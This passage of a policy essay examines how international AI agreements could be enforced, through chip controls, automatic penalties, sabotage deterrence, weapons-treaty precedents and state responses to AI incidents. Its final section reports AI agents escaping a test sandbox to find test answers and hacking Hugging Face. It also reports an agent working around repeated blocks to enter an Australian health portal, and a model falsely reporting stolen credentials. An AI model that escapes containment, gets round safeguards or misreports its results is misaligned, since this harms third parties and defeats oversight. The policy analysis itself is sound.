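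Koopmanschap and Barten list export controls among the technical mechanisms for enforcing an AI agreement, but no such agreement currently exists. The November rule applies to Chinese companies because of where they are headquartered, whatever they intend to do with the chips, and they cannot avoid it by accepting safety inspections. The 2025 truce over rare earths also showed that Washington will trade export restrictions for commercial concessions. These controls look much more like rivalry than accountability. The blacklisting of Megaspeed is closer to enforcement, but it enforces American rules rather than an international agreement.

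Supporters reasonably reply that chip controls could make American restraint possible. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others argue that the United States can slow its own frontier development only if China slows down too. This argument would be more convincing if the United States had bound itself to slow down. Controls would become an enforcement tool if chip-producing countries promised to supply any state that accepted inspections and to cut off any state that refused, including each other. Belfield's chips agreement comes close to this, and the same factories and licensing offices could operate it.

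### Penalties that apply automatically

Negotiating a penalty after a violation takes time and lets the accused state seek allies. A treaty could instead fix the penalty in advance and make it difficult to block, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did with UN sanctions. At the World Trade Organization, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear cases, so a government that loses can now stall the ruling by appealing.

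Enforcement through hardware could be harder to obstruct. Finke describes proposals in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so any member could halt a violator's AI development by withholding its key. Doing so would cause little immediate harm to the member withholding the key, but that member would already have given its rivals the same power over its own AI industry. A government might reasonably fear that a rival would withhold its key during a trade dispute.

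Requiring several members to agree would reduce the danger of punishing an innocent state, but some real violations would be missed. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies this trade-off in a coalition of four. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each member, independently of the others, recognises a real violation 80 per cent of the time and mistakes innocent activity for a violation 10 per cent of the time.

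| Votes needed out of four | Chance of punishing a real violation | Chance of punishing innocent activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 34% |
| 2 | 97% | 5% |
| 3 | 82% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 41% | 0.01% |

Requiring two or three votes looks best here. Requiring unanimity would miss most violations, and nearly all of them if the accused state also had a vote. In practice the members would share intelligence and make some of the same mistakes, so false alarms would be more common than in the table.

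State A could also avoid a treaty's penalties by leaving first. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long and members may need to respond to a competitor outside the treaty. The draft treaty on MIRI's website requires 12 months. A short notice period makes governments more willing to join, but a state planning to race would then need to hide its plans for only a few months.

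### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a much harsher deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence if it could sabotage the project first. They want governments to turn this expectation into a stable arrangement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened state would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if the rival continued, and physically attack data centres only as a last resort. Governments would make clear what would provoke each step, build data centres far from cities, and use the threat of these attacks to obtain inspections.

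In the inspection model, sabotage mainly reduces what a state gains by cheating. If spies discover half of all secret projects and sabotage stops half of those, a project still succeeds three times in four. To deter cheating, the loss from a failed project would then have to be three times the gain from a successful one, which is difficult when the prize is world dominance.

Critics dispute almost every step of the proposal. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that it lacks a clear trigger. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, but MIRI thinks that may leave too little time to respond. MIRI also warns that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. This concern looks stronger now than when MIRI raised it. Rhodium Group describes AI's contribution to AI research as a spectrum along which laboratories have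 been moving for years.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. They also say that most projections have automated research taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Their point about vagueness is fair, but automated research is harder to detect than a wrecked power grid because it happens inside a company's servers.

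*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is mainly about whether states can see what their rivals are doing. A country might attack by mistake after seeing a rival stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service, or it might watch the chips closely and miss a better algorithm. American officials said DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025. MIRI adds that the deterrence plan is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but needs the threat to obtain inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect ordinary spying to come first and formal verification to develop from it.

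Another danger is escalation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, fears a standoff in which each side is ready to start a war over ambiguous intelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impossible, leaving missiles as the only option. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence and would exist without their proposal, which at least gives the two sides a series of smaller steps at which to stop. They have a point about the source of the danger, but a public doctrine of sabotage could also lead generals on both sides to prepare for it.

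Sabotage might also fail. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. MIRI notes that developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy, and that Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept going. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, and that moving or protecting them would slow a racing state down. They think a delay is worth having even if the project survives.

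In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the attack that prompts a response is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ. They argue that under MAIM a state acts before its rival succeeds, so it does not need to survive a first strike, and that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it.

MAIM differs from accountability because the target need not have broken any rule and the saboteur need not explain itself. A missile strike on a data centre would also normally violate the UN Charter, since training a model is not an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think, however, that states could come to treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. MIRI's draft treaty offers more accountability, at least between members, because they would have accepted the limit beforehand. Scher and colleagues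 would also have each attack reviewed to prevent abuse.

Some researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, propose nearly the opposite. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each to make its society and data centres harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. The two approaches are hard to combine, because threats against data centres are less effective when the data centres are well protected. The choice depends largely on whether superintelligence would arrive suddenly. Mazarr expects many small, uneven advances, none of which would let one country dominate, in which case threatening war over any of them makes little sense.

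### Would any of this bind the United States or China?

The best argument that a pause between two countries could be enforced rests on reciprocity. If China broke a pause agreed with the United States, the United States could resume development, and vice versa. Neither would need a court or the Security Council, because the law of treaties lets one party suspend a two-party agreement after the other's material breach. The threat is credible because a country that discovers the other is cheating has a strong reason to resume. In the meantime, each could withhold something the other wants, such as chips or rare earths.

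Fear of sabotage might also deter states. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers the case in which the United States leads, and estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then attack and delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These figures are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that a government should neither rely on this kind of deterrence nor ignore it.

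The strongest argument for answering no is that every other consequence is weak against these two countries. Each can veto Security Council action and retaliate against sanctions, and Finke concludes that without shared control of the chips, they would face only minor material pressure to comply. Reciprocity also fails if the first country to cheat gains a lead the other cannot close. In Gan's model, no affordable amount of monitoring keeps two equal countries in the agreement if both believe that a secret six-month head start would be decisive.

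Reciprocity could probably hold the two countries to an agreement made early, while neither expects a lead of a few months to decide the contest. It looks much less reliable later. Most other countries cannot veto a resolution or make their own advanced chips, so the threat of losing access to chips is already strong enough to back a treaty.

In Gan's model, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader if it has much less compute, but only 4.4 months if it has the same amount. American chip controls that maintained a wide gap in compute would therefore give the United States more time to respond if China cheated, but would not give China more time if the United States did. China would also have to agree to a pause that kept it behind.

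## What nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties show

Governments have tried inspections, sanctions and bombing to enforce limits on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The record shows which treaty designs held, which failed and how long cheating went unnoticed. It cannot show that AI will follow the same course, because the cases are few and the technologies differ. It also leaves out undiscovered violations.

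### Nuclear safeguards in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Five members may keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Every other member promises not to acquire them and must accept safeguards, which require it to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let inspectors check it. The IAEA can report a breach to the UN Security Council but cannot impose sanctions.

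Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb in about 1982. Inspectors kept visiting the declared parts of its main nuclear site and reported nothing wrong, although some of the secret work was happening in nearby buildings. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council ordered it to let inspectors into any site. That June, inspectors photographed trucks driving away with enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The IAEA declared Iraq in breach within three weeks and had dismantled the programme by the late 1990s.

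In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly because it claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors had just searched for months and found no evidence of this, and they were right. Good inspections do not help much if a powerful government rejects their findings.

**North Korea** joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated a little plutonium once. Within months, laboratory tests on samples from the site showed that it had done so several times. In 1993 North Korea refused the IAEA access to two more sites and threatened to leave the treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years, then collapsed after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October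 2006. The UN imposed sanctions, but recent estimates put North Korea's arsenal at about 50 warheads. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

**Iran** hid parts of its nuclear work for 18 years. An exiled opposition group exposed its enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA formally found a breach in 2005, and the UN imposed sanctions in December 2006. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted closer inspections in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but the United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

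On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again declared Iran in breach of its safeguards duties. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. In the months that followed, inspectors could not confirm what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

Britain, France and Germany then used the deal's "snapback" clause. Once a participant complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to end the suspension but not to prolong it. The three governments complained on 28 August. Russia and China proposed a delay, which won four of the 15 votes, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

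The clause worked as its drafters intended, and it is the best precedent for automatic penalties in an AI treaty. But Russia and China called the return of sanctions invalid and refused to apply them, so only some countries enforced the penalty even though it legally bound them all. The penalty did not bring peace either. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) mentions attacks in the Iran war that repeatedly shut the Strait of Hormuz.

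### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Members must declare and destroy their stocks, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections. Syria joined in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

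Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and American missiles hit a Syrian airbase three days later. In October a joint UN and OPCW team blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, so the team shut down.

In June 2018 the OPCW's members got around the veto by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These steps established the facts but did not disarm Syria. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government promised to cooperate, and in 2025 the OPCW said it had more than 100 suspected sites to examine.

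### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention but ran a huge secret weapons programme throughout the treaty's first years, employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States raised its suspicions the following year, Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in October 1989, when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia agreed to let American and British experts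 visit some of its laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years. Russia faced no sanctions over the programme, and no state had taken the case to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence laboratories. AI developers would have similar objections to inspections.

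### American and Russian strategic weapons

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia took effect in February 2011. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* gives the treaty's main limits as 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers for each country. Both countries had made the required cuts by the deadline of 5 February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020).

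Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in ten of these inspectors arrived at a base at short notice, chose one missile and counted its warheads. The two countries also exchanged data and sent each other thousands of notifications about weapons movements.

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation altogether and demanded an end to American support for Ukraine. The United States withheld its own data and notifications as a countermeasure. This was proportionate and easy to reverse, but it did not bring Russia back. American officials later judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Without inspections, they relied on satellites and other "national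 technical means" and could not be sure.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's limits informally for a year. Russia then said it would respect them for as long as the United States did. China, which has over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, refuses to join talks on limits. In November 2026 the three countries' leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, as Reuters reports in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

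The Federation of American Scientists concludes that governments can no longer keep arms control separate from their other disputes. Russia linked New START to the war in Ukraine, and in 2024 China suspended nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. An AI treaty between Washington and Beijing would be exposed to the same disputes, especially because Taiwan makes most of the chips used for AI.

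### How long the cheating lasted

| Case | What exposed the breach | Time from breach to exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | Inspections after a lost war | About 9 years |
| North Korea's false declaration | Laboratory tests on samples | Months |
| Iran's hidden nuclear work | An exiled opposition group | About 17 years |
| Syria's 2017 sarin attack | An international investigation | Under 7 months to name the attacker |
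| The Soviet biological programme | A defector | About 14 years |
| Russia's suspension of New START | Russia's own announcement | None |

Inspectors found violations quickly when they were already in the right place. In Iraq and Iran, they were checking declared sites while undeclared nuclear work went on elsewhere. After Iraq, the IAEA wrote an Additional Protocol that gives it wider access, though states can decline to sign it. This history supports Koopmanschap and Barten's view that the search for hidden sites is the weakest part of AI verification. It also supports protecting whistleblowers, since outsiders and defectors exposed two of the three longest violations.

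Exposure did not reliably lead to compliance. Iraq disarmed after a military defeat. North Korea built its bomb anyway, and Russia protected Syria.

### Which nuclear inspection tools carry over

OpenAI's founders proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects several overlapping institutions instead. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, leaves that argument aside and compares 24 of the IAEA's verification tools with possible equivalents for AI. The comparison asks how hard each would be to build, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. Krawec discusses three in detail:

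| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Feasibility now |
|---|---|---|
| A database of public information about nuclear activity | A public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a state must declare | Developers publish more about incidents, audits and safety tests | Medium, because it depends on companies' goodwill |
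| An itemised list of all nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low, because no international body can demand it |

The IAEA's software collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts then correct the labels, each spending between five minutes and an hour a day. A similar system for AI would be cheap. However, Global Security Review notes that states have been reluctant to let even the IAEA use open-source data, and a state that disliked the findings could more easily dismiss a database run by independent researchers than one run by the IAEA.

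Krawec's ratings measure how easily each tool could be introduced. Public information is the easiest to introduce but not the most useful. It can point inspectors to a suspicious site, as the announcement about Natanz did, but only after somebody reveals the site. The hardware list would do much more to enforce a limit on training, and it is rated low because there is no agency, not because of a technical problem.

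Many of the IAEA's other tools measure nuclear material directly and do not carry over to AI. Enrichment and plutonium work leave traces that a laboratory can find on a cloth wiped across a surface, which is how inspectors caught North Korea. An AI training run leaves no similar traces.

The agency's accounting method carries over to chips but not to models. Inspectors compare the material a site should have with what they can measure, and a shortfall suggests that someone has removed some. Missing chips would show up as a shortfall too, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

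Krawec also recommends the IAEA's practice of cross-checking a state's declarations, inspectors' findings and reports from outsiders. This requires staff but no new technology. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a rising workload and a tight budget, and the number of data centres is growing much faster than the number of reactors.

### Non-proliferation, limits or a monopoly

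*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares three main ways for states to jointly control a powerful military technology.

The first approach is non-proliferation, in which a few powers keep the technology, agree on norms for using it, stop it from spreading and share its benefits with everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this has the strongest precedent. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Powerful states like the arrangement because it preserves their lead and does not require inspectors on their territory, but for the same reasons it would do little to hold the United States or China to account. It also assumes that these powers eventually lose interest in taking further risks. That may be less true of AI than of nuclear weapons, because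 a slightly better model may always be worth having, while another warhead adds little once a country can destroy its enemy.

Verified limits would also bind the leading powers, which would address more of the danger, including accidents during development. But inspectors would have to find cheating early enough for other states to stop it, in far less time than the nine years that Iraq had.

The third option is an international monopoly, in which one body controls the technology or the inputs it needs. In 1946 an American government committee proposed this for nuclear energy because it did not believe inspections alone could provide security. The United States took a version called the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring because any large private project would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to work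 out what each project was for. But whoever captured the monopoly would have enormous power. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is too early to choose among the three.

They claim there is no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention fits this claim, because the nuclear powers already had a more reliable way to kill on that scale. So does the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which the United States left once the technology looked more promising.

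Other treaties test the claim harder:

- **Strategic arms treaties.** Emery-Xu and colleagues list START I and New START as relying only on national technical means. This is wrong. START I allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, so great powers have accepted intrusive checks on their most important weapons. But these treaties capped numbers and let both sides keep developing better missiles.
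- **The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.** The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's sites. Both could still cover many of the same targets with missiles launched from aircraft, ships and submarines.
- **The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty.** Five powers capped their fleets of battleships, then the strongest weapons at sea, and scrapped dozens of ships. Cruisers and aircraft could replace battleships only in part. The limits lasted until Japan's withdrawal took effect at the end of 1936.

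The naval treaty comes closest to a counterexample, though it limited the number and size of ships, not research. The claim holds, but partly because "ready substitute" is flexible enough that, with hindsight, one can find a substitute for almost any weapon that states agreed to give up.

If the claim is roughly right, it helps predict which AI limits are realistic. Governments that agreed not to let AI launch nuclear weapons would have a ready substitute, because officers already do that job. If they agreed to stop training more capable models, they would have no substitute unless they were content with the models they have. History therefore supports the narrow prohibition much more strongly than the broad halt.

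### How far the comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. These works commonly acknowledge that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, that it changes quickly and that governments do not share a fear of it comparable to the fear after Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it provides concepts such as deterrence, offers cautionary examples of designs that fail and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That seems right, although a review limited to works that draw on nuclear history was likely to find the comparison useful. These uses do not depend on AI behaving like uranium, but using the comparison to predict that an AI treaty will work would.

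**Copying** is the most serious difference. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Someone who steals the finished model can use it as soon as they have enough chips to run it, which is far fewer than it took to train. Nuclear designs are also easy to copy, but they are harder to use. The network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge drawings to Iran in 1987, and Iran did not enrich uranium to the level used in power stations until 2006, because it had to build and master the machines.

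**Private ownership** of AI is less of an obstacle to international regulation than it first appears. The OPCW inspects commercial chemical plants in dozens of countries, under rules that protect trade secrets. Emery-Xu and colleagues think companies may be easier to control than states, since regulators can fine them. They doubt this advantage will last, because governments are likely to take a larger role as AI becomes more important to their armies.

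**Speed** is a harder problem. The If Anyone Builds It draft notes that START I took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold in that time. Amendments are faster but still slow. After Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took until June 2020 to add such agents to the list of chemicals that states must declare. At that rate of decline, a compute threshold would have become about 12 times too high over the same period.

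But the attack was already illegal, because the Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. An AI treaty could copy this design, with a lasting ban on certain purposes and a technical list that an agency can update quickly. However, purpose is often clear only after an attack. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, and investigators could prove that Syria had made it a weapon only after Syria dropped it on people.

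The main reply to these objections is that chips can be controlled as uranium is, because so few firms can make them. Belfield's proposed agency and chips agreement both depend on this. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of a machine needed to produce the most advanced chips. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker finds significant similarities between verifying nuclear and AI agreements, including the need to protect secrets and track equipment with civilian uses. However, Baker thinks governments are less willing to pay for costly checks on AI, at least while they give its dangers a low priority.

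Hatz reports that researchers who favour chip controls see two limits to the nuclear comparison. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they give off no radiation, and nuclear technology has no close parallel to a released AI model. The comparison therefore works well for new training runs but poorly for models that already exist. Even for training, chip controls would mostly delay development, much as the 1994 deal froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. An eight-year delay would be very valuable in AI, but only if governments also kept the chips already in use from becoming enough to train the models they want to prevent.

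## How states responded to real AI incidents

In the four cases below, governments mostly complained to a company, sanctioned an organisation or changed their own laws. None is known to have brought a legal claim against another state.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. It said the intrusion was unlike anything it had handled before (Bailey, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, 2026). Five days later OpenAI admitted that two of its models were responsible (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, and they left the test environment to find the answers to the test.

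The UN's Scientific Panel on AI, an expert body that advises governments, described the incident in September. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Panel said that a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the platform. This is consistent with OpenAI's account of two models, since two models can run many agents at once. The Panel can explain an incident to governments, but it has no power to rule on who was responsible.

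Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, though it found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that OpenAI admitted the company to its trusted access programme for cyber defence, and that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, credited OpenAI's cooperation.

The United States is the obvious state to link to the incident because OpenAI is based there. Hugging Face is also American, so no foreign government had a clear claim. Two days after OpenAI's admission, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. The Act would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. On 24 July, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published an advisory about the risks of AI agents. The agency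 did not know that an OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website.

### Australia's health statistics

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that second intrusion in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). An OpenAI research team had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the model was repeatedly blocked but worked around the blocks and got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server.

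The harm was slight. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", because the portal held aggregated statistics and nobody's medical records, as China's state news agency reported in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The delay in reporting it angered the government more. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

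| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Australian staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
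| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI knew about the incident for at least 29 days before it told Australia. The Australian government took another 14 days to tell the public, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident only nine days after OpenAI's email arrived. Prime Minister Albanese's own department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, conducted the official inquiry, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but it also found that the government's procedures suited malicious attacks and were not designed to recognise an incident like this one.

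Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether to refer the matter to the police. By 29 September, OpenAI had apologised to Australia and promised an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Many victims of state hacking get less than this, though here the response came from a company rather than a state.

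When Albanese announced the incident, he asked nothing of the American government. On the same day, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents that month, whereas Australia, a close US ally, had learned of its own incident through a public inbox.

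### Could Australia have blamed the United States?

Early legal commentary on the 2026 incidents focused on national law. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* covers Australian criminal and privacy law, and also mentions three intrusions by Anthropic's model that the company reported on 30 July. Buchalter's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* (2026) cites the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the EU's data protection regulation. None of these laws makes the United States accountable to Australia.

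A claim against the United States would probably have failed anyway. Nothing suggests that American officials directed OpenAI's research, so Australia would have had to show that the United States failed to exercise due diligence. The intrusion happened a month before the Hugging Face case became public, so the United States could have argued that it had no warning. Copying some aggregated statistics also falls well short of the "significant harm" needed to breach the no-harm rule.

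The next victim could argue more strongly that the United States had been warned. *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity". *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) lists the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education among the agents' targets. This makes it even less likely that the US government was behind the intrusions, but it also means that American officials can hardly call another one unforeseeable. If they still left testing entirely to the companies and an agent then did serious damage abroad, the victim would have a credible due diligence claim.

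Australia has chosen to change its own law instead. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies, including for failing to report cyber incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a possible new crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Hacking laws usually require a person who meant to break in or knew they had no permission, and such a person is hard to identify when an AI agent chooses its own route. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

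The proposed crime would apply to companies much the same standard that due diligence applies to states. It should be easier to use, because Australian courts could apply it without the US government's consent. But Australia would still need leverage over a company whose staff and computers are mostly in America, so the review recommends encouraging AI firms to set up research and training in Australia. One drawback is that ministers might be reluctant to fine a company they had just persuaded to invest.

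### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group of hackers had used its model, Claude, to spy on about 30 organisations around the world. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation. The model also produced false results, sometimes claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work.

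Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. China denied involvement, and its foreign ministry objected to accusations made without evidence. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check the finding. Anthropic had some credibility because it held the account records and gained little by revealing that spies had misused its product. But it also campaigns for tighter controls on chip sales to China, and a story about Chinese spies supports its case.

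Here the developer and the user were linked to different states:

- **China, the alleged user's state.** If Chinese officials ran or directed the group, its acts were China's. A victim would still need a rule that China had broken, and international law does not generally prohibit espionage. Governments disagree about whether breaking into a foreign computer without damaging it violates sovereignty. France has argued that it can, while Britain does not recognise a separate rule of this kind for cyberspace.
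- **The United States, the developer's state.** It did not spy on anyone, so a victim could complain only that it had supervised Anthropic badly. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days it closed accounts and notified victims and the authorities. That quick response would help the American defence, even though Anthropic acted on its own initiative.

Anthropic banned the hackers' accounts but did not name the victims. No government publicly identified itself as a victim or demanded anything from China. A victim government may have protested in private, as governments often do over spying, partly because they also spy and do not want to encourage a rule against it.

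When someone uses a foreign AI model in an attack, responsibility for the attack should fall mainly on the user's state. Otherwise, China could direct an attack using an American model and blame the United States because the developer was careless. The developer's state is better placed to make companies detect misuse and warn victims, so it should be held responsible for failures to do that. Both states can be at fault at once, because one state's wrongful conduct does not excuse the other's.

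### Election disinformation and sanctions

On 31 December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, over disinformation related to the 2024 US presidential election. The Treasury tied the Center to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, and said the Center had used AI tools to produce disinformation for a network of at least 100 websites posing as news outlets. It also said that the Center had arranged a manipulated video to smear a vice-presidential candidate, and that the GRU had paid for the server that ran the AI tools.

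The Treasury also sanctioned the Center's director, Valery Korovin, and the Iranian Cognitive Design Production Center, which it linked to the Revolutionary Guards. The Iranian organisation had planned operations to inflame political tensions among American voters, but in its announcement the Treasury did not accuse it of using AI, so only the Russian part of the case is evidence about AI.

American voters and the people who were smeared were the direct victims. The sanctions froze any property the organisations had in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with them. The US government did not ask for compensation, and Russia denied interfering. The sanctions came eight weeks after the vote, so at best they could deter the next interference campaign.

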